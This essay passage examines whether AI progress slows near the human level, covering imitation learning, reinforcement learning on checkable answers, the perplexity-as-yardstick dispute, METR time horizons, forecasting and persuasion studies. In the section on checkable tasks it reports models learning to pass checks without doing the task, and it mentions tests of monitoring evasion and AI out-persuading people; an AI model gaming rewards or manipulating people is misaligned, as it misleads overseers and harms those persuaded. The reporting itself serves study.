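KataGo and AlphaZero learned from their own games, so a shortage of good human examples could not have limited them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn from text that people wrote. If human training data keeps progress near the human level, the effect should appear in systems like these.

### How a copy can beat the players it learned from

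Imitation training pushes a system to match its examples, including their mistakes, so a perfect copy of one player would play only as well as that player.

A system that has learned from many players can do better by combining them. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the others spread evenly over six poor moves. A network that picks moves in the same proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, but a network that always picks the most common move finds it every time. Designers control this with a setting called temperature, T, which changes each move's probability p to

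p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum covers all the moves. Lower temperatures favour the most common move. This helps only if players make different mistakes, as the table shows.

| Temperature | Best move's share if the other 60% split over six moves | Best move's share if the other 60% fall into one trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

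In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained three chess networks on online games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At low temperature, the first two networks played at about 1500, better than anyone they had learned from. The third did not beat its sources, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in its training games. In their theory, low temperature is essential because a network that picks each move as often as its teachers did can only match their average result, which is never better than the best teacher's.

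All three networks were far below the best humans, so the experiment doesn't show how much averaging would help at that level. It probably helps less there, because grandmasters make fewer mistakes and study the same openings with the same engines. Low temperature only removes errors, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that it produces new abstract reasoning. Pure imitation could therefore stall not far above the human level.

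### Training that goes beyond the examples

While developing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind trained one network on human games and another of the same design through self-play. The human-trained network started out stronger and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Master learned first from human games and then from self-play, and it became far stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol. A system that starts with human examples can therefore keep improving past the best humans if it can later learn from something else.

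Language models can do this through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each final answer or runs the code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. In a common version, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on

advantage = reward − average reward for all attempts at the same problem

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 2 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.125, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one −0.125. Training makes the steps in the two correct attempts much more likely and the steps in the others slightly less likely. When all 16 attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that problem.

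This procedure never compares the model's answer with a human's, so it has no built-in human limit. But the model must sometimes succeed to learn. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a set of 16 attempts will include a success only 1.6% of the time. Training on human text beforehand gives the model a good enough start for reinforcement learning to work.

### Predicting text better than people

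In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains how to score these predictions. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, that token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. The model's loss is the average surprisal, and its perplexity is 2 raised to that average. For example, if a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of ½, ¼, ¼ and 1/16, the surprisals are 1, 2, 2 and 4 bits. The average is 2.25 bits and the perplexity is about 4.8, as if the model were choosing among roughly five equally likely tokens.

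Predicting human text is a different skill from writing it, and can be much harder. A chemist reporting the result of an experiment only has to read it off an instrument, but predicting that result from the preceding text requires knowing the chemistry. A model can therefore keep getting better at prediction long after it writes as well as the people who produced its training text.

Shlegeris and colleagues tested people and models on the same web text in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). People guessed the next token correctly about 29% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. People also did consistently worse than much smaller models on accuracy and perplexity. One of these, GPT-2-large, came out in 2019, so models had passed people at this task by then.

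*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that models may have beaten people partly because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning. People rarely practise guessing tokens, so the result is weak evidence of the best a trained human could do.

The loss curve does not bend at the human level. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study of models ranging from under a thousand parameters (adjustable numbers) to 1.5 billion, trained on web text similar to the text that Shlegeris and colleagues used. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the loss by about 11%, across a huge range that must include the human level. Returns diminish, because each further reduction takes ten times as much computing power as the last, but they diminish at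 the same rate below and above human performance.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

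Progress in text prediction was flat before this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. By 2025, models had been better than people at text prediction for years, and the flat curve could have been taken as a sign that they had reached a limit.

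The sevenfold figure is uncertain. The code sample was small, and during the period OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Anthropic's curve shows a much smaller change. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the loss of its models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. By November, Anthropic's best released model had reached 0.237, a fall of 0.022 a year since April. Counting an unreleased model, which had reached 0.225, would make the recent pace about twice the earlier one. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

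### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set common safety limits. In his view, most techniques that make models useful draw on an ability the models gain by learning to predict data. Perplexity also sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't run out of hard questions as quickly as ordinary tests do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins.

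On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, to be loosened as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, though they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki's essay four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. His main evidence came from OpenAI's models. The table compares their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

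| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, but reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.5. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concluded that loss gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound.

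Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much perplexity misses. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and fitted

capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The value of c was 6.9 points a year, so models with the same perplexity still gained that much. The best models of this kind gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of that (35–75%) did not depend on better text prediction. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit pushed them to rely more on other methods.

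Kaplan's second objection was that developers could easily make perplexity look worse than it should, because customers don't pay for perplexity. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

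Lower perplexity shows that a model has improved, but it also can't show when the model passed people in general ability or how far ahead the model is now. The available evidence suggests that people predict text worse than a 2019 model that was much less capable than they were at most other tasks. By this measure, every model on OpenAI's chart, including GPT-3.5, is probably superhuman.

Kaplan suggested combining loss with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Only the last compares AI with people directly, since it measures how much faster research goes with AI than with human researchers alone.

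### Results at or above the best humans

Programming contests provide a clear record of human performance. In 2024, OpenAI's models rose from a rating of 808 (GPT-4o) to 2724 (o3) on the contest site Codeforces, though the best humans were still far ahead. In September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11.

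The perfect score shows that AI had passed the best team, but not how fast it improved afterwards. Contests with open-ended scores are more useful for measuring that. In one such contest in July 2025, programmers had ten hours to find the best solution they could to an optimisation problem, and the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model.

Open mathematical problems also have an obvious human reference point, because nobody has solved them. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The community around Lean, a language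 for computer-checked proofs, certified his proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Three results in seven months suggest that progress sped up in 2026, but they don't give a measurable rate, because nobody knows how much harder one open problem is than another. Some may have been open mainly because few people had tried the right approach. Alpöge also guided Claude's work, so the Riemann proof shows what a mathematician and an AI system could do together.

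METR's time horizons make it possible to measure a rate. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and recorded which tasks each model completed. They then fitted a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

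Progress has since accelerated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. These figures are hard to compare because the tasks changed, so the shorter doubling time is better evidence of acceleration than the rise from one hour to 27.

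This scale uses units of human time, but no point on it represents human-level ability. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, but it may finish the others in minutes and do many short tasks better than anyone. When Kinniment and colleagues compared models directly with skilled people, the models usually matched or beat them on coding and optimisation tasks. The scale also can't include tasks that no person can complete, because there is no human time to record.

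The Epoch Capabilities Index works somewhat like Elo ratings, but with tests as opponents. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it places models and tests on one scale, using the results of models that have taken different sets of tests. In a simplified form, the chance that a model with capability C passes a question of difficulty D is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. As with Elo, only differences matter.

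Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when developers began putting more effort into reinforcement learning and models that reason before answering. The pace has remained high, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro scoring 154 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 setting a record of 174 a year later. According to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis, OpenAI's text prediction improved sharply in 2026, but this did not produce a similar acceleration in the index.

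Epoch AI's index has no agreed human score. Researchers could in principle add one by having people take the tests, but the score would depend on whom they chose. A team of experts from every field would do much better than a single expert, who would do badly outside their own field. We therefore can't tell whether progress on the index slowed at the human level, though it did not slow over a period in which models passed human experts on many individual tests.

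### Are gains faster where answers can be checked?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. The way models learn gives a good reason to expect this gap. A program can grade millions of proofs or pieces of code, and a model can learn from every success, including those beyond any human's ability. Because no program can reliably grade a business strategy or a novel, developers have to rely on human judges or on models trained to predict human judgments, and training with either can reward answers that merely look good.

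The results fit this explanation. The clearest superhuman achievements are in contest programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the work. The maintainers in METR's earlier study would have rejected many AI-written fixes that passed automatic tests, because the tests covered only part of what makes code good.

Training on a checkable part of a task can also widen this gap. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. Kaplan warned that heavy training can amplify a design mistake in even one of them, teaching the model to seek a high score instead of doing what its designers wanted. Some of the apparent progress on checkable tasks may therefore come from models learning to pass the check without getting better at the task.

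But part of the gap could come from measurement. Judges' mistakes can hide improvements in open-ended work, so gains would be easier to see on checkable tasks even if models improved equally fast at both kinds. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so skill at open-ended work has not stalled.

It seems most plausible that gains really are faster where answers can be checked, but nobody has measured the difference well. For open-ended work, slower progress near the human level could come from weaker training signals, from judges who can't see the improvement, or from both. In chess, game results solved both problems because Stockfish's developers used them to guide their work and to measure the engine's progress.

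## Arguments about whether the human level is a special point

People disagree about whether AI progress will slow near the human level, and both sides rely partly on general arguments. Some of these arguments can be tested against the record in games.

### Human ability as an accident of evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that the familiar scale of intelligence, from "village idiot" to Einstein, covers a tiny part of the real one. He drew a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end.

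He argues that evolution adapted human brains for hunting and for arguing over who gets more meat, not for physics, so they do physics and similar work inefficiently. People need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. The best human performance is therefore probably far below what is possible, and an AI should pass it without slowing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the same conclusion in a talk quoted in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, saying "The train doesn't stop at humanville station."

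Another reason to place humans low on the scale is that the first species able to build a technological civilisation would probably start as soon as it was capable of it. Humans may therefore be close to the minimum ability needed.

Chess fits this argument. Evolution did not prepare people for the game, and engines improved about as fast in the fourteen years after passing the human record as they had before. But we can't infer from human ability in general how far programs can surpass the best humans at a particular task. Marion Tinsley had the same kind of brain as everyone else, yet he played checkers almost perfectly, which left programs little room to do better.

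In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a single scale can represent intelligence across species. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. This is a good reason to distrust conclusions that treat intelligence as one quantity, but it matters less for a single game or task, where a usable scale exists.

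### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also made a separate claim, that the human range is narrow. Yudkowsky pointed out that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, so their brains are far closer in design to each other than to a chimpanzee's. Bostrom expected AI to go from the village idiot to beyond the physicist Edward Witten in "a few moments".

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replied that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will cross the range of human intelligence quickly. She compared people to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because of a broken fuel tank. Repairing one takes an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done, but designing the first car that fast might take two centuries. Harmful mutations could similarly explain much of the variation in human intelligence,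 whether or not intelligence is hard to design.

Evidence from games supports Grace on this point. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), she noted that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner to champion, and backgammon programs about two. AI Impacts later estimated that chess programs took 49 years. Over that time they gained about 43 rating points a year, close to their pace after 2006, though the starting rating is poorly sourced.

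The human range in chess is therefore wide, and there was plenty of room above it. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein, but he did not withdraw his claim about the space above Einstein. Chess may exaggerate the human range in general intelligence. One reader of Grace's post suggested that the best players might just be much better trained than the rest.

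Grace also gave a reason why general AI might cross the range faster. She estimated that chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing power, while doubling the size of a human brain would add roughly 300. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Since the correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, that corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence. Grace called the calculation very rough, and it assumes the correlation holds far beyond the size of any real human brain.

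### Four reasons progress might slow at the human level

Several other arguments do give the human level a special role. They imply different kinds of slowdown.

| Suggested cause | Where progress should slow | What should restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples run out | In systems that imitate people, near the level of their examples | Learning from results |
| Funding and attention fall | In all systems, after a famous victory | New sponsors or volunteers |
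| Tests and tools assume human performance | Mainly in measured scores | Harder tests and better tools |
| The task leaves little headroom | In all systems, just above the best humans | Nothing |

A shortage of examples of top performance should slow AI systems before they reach the level of the best humans, because ordinary players and writers produce far more games and text than champions do. This shortage should stop mattering once a system can learn from results, as AlphaGo did through self-play and language models now do on problems with checkable answers. It could plausibly still slow progress on work that only people can judge.

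The attention argument works only if sponsors mainly want a famous victory. DeepMind did stop developing AlphaGo in the year it beat Ke Jie. In chess, however, volunteers and small teams kept improving engines long after humans stopped being serious opponents.

The top rating on the Swedish list of chess engines hardly moved between 2008 and 2013, then climbed again after volunteers began testing changes on Fishtest. The timing suggests that organised effort matters. But the recovery did not need a famous match or a large sponsor, so chess is strong evidence against the idea that progress must slow once machines have passed humans. It is weaker evidence about other fields. Chess engines run on home computers, while volunteers could not easily pay to train a leading language model, and the rules of chess settle the result of every game without a human judge.

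Developers can also have a commercial incentive to keep improving an AI after it passes the best humans, if they have to beat other AIs to earn anything. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a developer whose forecasting AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The developer did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

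Tests designed for human-level performance can make progress appear to slow when it hasn't, as draws did in chess. Progress itself can also slow, for example if developers depend on reviewers who can't tell which of two superhuman answers is better.

Little headroom is the only one of the four causes that no change in method, money or measurement could remove. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) distinguish between two kinds of task with little headroom, those so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, and those so hard that even an extremely intelligent system could not do them well.

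### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has little room to outperform trained people at many real-world tasks. They argue that people's main disadvantage against machines is speed, which matters in chess but not in most other work. In many tasks, much of the error comes from unpredictable randomness, and they think trained people are already close to the lowest error possible. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple automated tools.

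A common way to score forecasts shows what such a limit means. The forecaster states a probability q, and the score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event's true chance is p, then

expected error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Better judgment can remove only the first term. If p is 70%, someone who says 60% has an expected error of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, still has 0.21.

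But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose more research could divide a set of questions, each with a 70% chance, into two equal groups with chances of 90% and 50%. The lowest possible average error would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. An AI that finds more relevant information could therefore do better than a limit based on what people usually know. One commercial system that Alexander tried cited 212 sources for a single forecast.

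In the latest comparisons, AI is about level with the best human forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

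The institute also reported that Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions from prediction markets, which it considers in some ways a better test of human-like judgment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of these questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little more than a look at the data. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.)

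A more serious problem, raised in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), is that a near tie between Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's market questions is weak evidence that they are equally skilled. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, so anyone could get close to both by copying it. By 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had demonstrably beaten that price on these questions, though those two came closest.

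*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports direct contests on the forecasting site Metaculus between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
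| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better, though four of the ten were ahead of every bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place on 20 August in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

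Alexander considers forecasting a good test of whether "there's something special about the human level". If AI forecasters reach the top human level and then stop improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about other skills. If AI forecasters go far beyond that level, people should expect the same in other skills. In July 2026 he thought two years would be enough to settle the question.

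The bots have only just caught up, so neither outcome has support yet. Even a long plateau could have more than one explanation. If unpredictable events caused it, better access to information should still reduce errors, and if the market price caused it, the bots should keep improving on questions without a price. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also wants to know how well AI does on less traditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

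### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. When they wrote, AI had no clear advantage even at ordinary persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans of only 0.02 standard deviations. Most of those studies used models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations.

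Newer models did much better in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved them. AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate experiment.

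| Human persuaders | Points moved by humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was reliably above the AI average.

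The AI's lead seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims per conversation changed opinions more, and counting only accurate claims predicted the effect less well.

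This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is irrelevant in most areas, because speed gave AI a clear lead in one of the areas they named. But AI only tied with the best debaters at human speed, which suggests that it was no better than they were at choosing what to say in a short message. It is possible to persuade people by text better than the best humans do, though perhaps mostly by delivering more information.

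In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The result doesn't refute the prediction about self-interest, since the sums were tiny and people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same objection to an earlier test with a £20 bonus.

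Lasting persuasion may have much less room for improvement. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

### The argument from chaos

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos puts a ceiling on some predictions, however intelligent the predictor. In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ₀ grows roughly as δ₀e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth and t is time. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it is useful only until

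t = ln(Δ/δ₀) / λ

Each time the initial error is halved, a chaotic system can be predicted the same amount of time further ahead. In a pinball machine, according to *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce. Measuring its position a million times more precisely would therefore allow someone to predict only eight or nine more bounces.

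Some uncertainty always remains because instruments have limited precision and quantum effects disturb even perfect measurements. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes important parts of human behaviour unpredictable. That would limit how well any AI could predict people or control them precisely over a long period.

The argument shows that some tasks have ceilings, but it gives no reason to think that humans are near them. Weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages when they forecast more than about ten days ahead, yet they have improved steadily at shorter ranges and far exceed what anyone could work out unaided. Heninger and Johnson expect many tasks to have plenty of room for improvement. The diminishing returns they describe also apply below the human level, so they don't imply that progress would slow abruptly there.

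An AI may not need to predict unpredictable things to do better than people. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggested asking an AI for plans that don't depend on such predictions. The persuasion experiments are a modest example of AI doing better without them, since it changed more minds mainly by supplying more claims.

### Growth and practical thresholds

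Passing the best humans can have large effects even if capability grows at a steady rate. Under the Elo formula, a 50-point gain raises a chess engine's expected score against the champion from 50% to 57% if the two start out equal, but only from 1.0% to 1.3% if the engine starts 800 points behind. A steady rise in rating can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough in match results.

Other thresholds may differ from the best human performance. A machine can replace a worker once it does the job well enough at a lower cost, which may happen long before it matches the best person. In some jobs, it may happen only once the machine is much more reliable than people. Alexander's forecast with 212 sources took five minutes and cost $8, while hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. At those prices, an AI that only matched superforecasters could greatly increase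 the use of forecasts.

Beating every opponent is a much higher threshold than beating the best humans in ordinary play. KataGo had surpassed professional players years before Kellin Pelrine learned to trap it. A machine may also beat people who work without AI but still do better with a human partner. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can now do little better than follow the engine's advice, but they don't expect AI in general to become meaningfully more capable than people who use it.

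Progress might speed up near the human level if AI could do AI research as well as the people who do it now, because developers could then apply much more effort to improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think such self-improvement is possible, but they expect automation to take over more of the research gradually.
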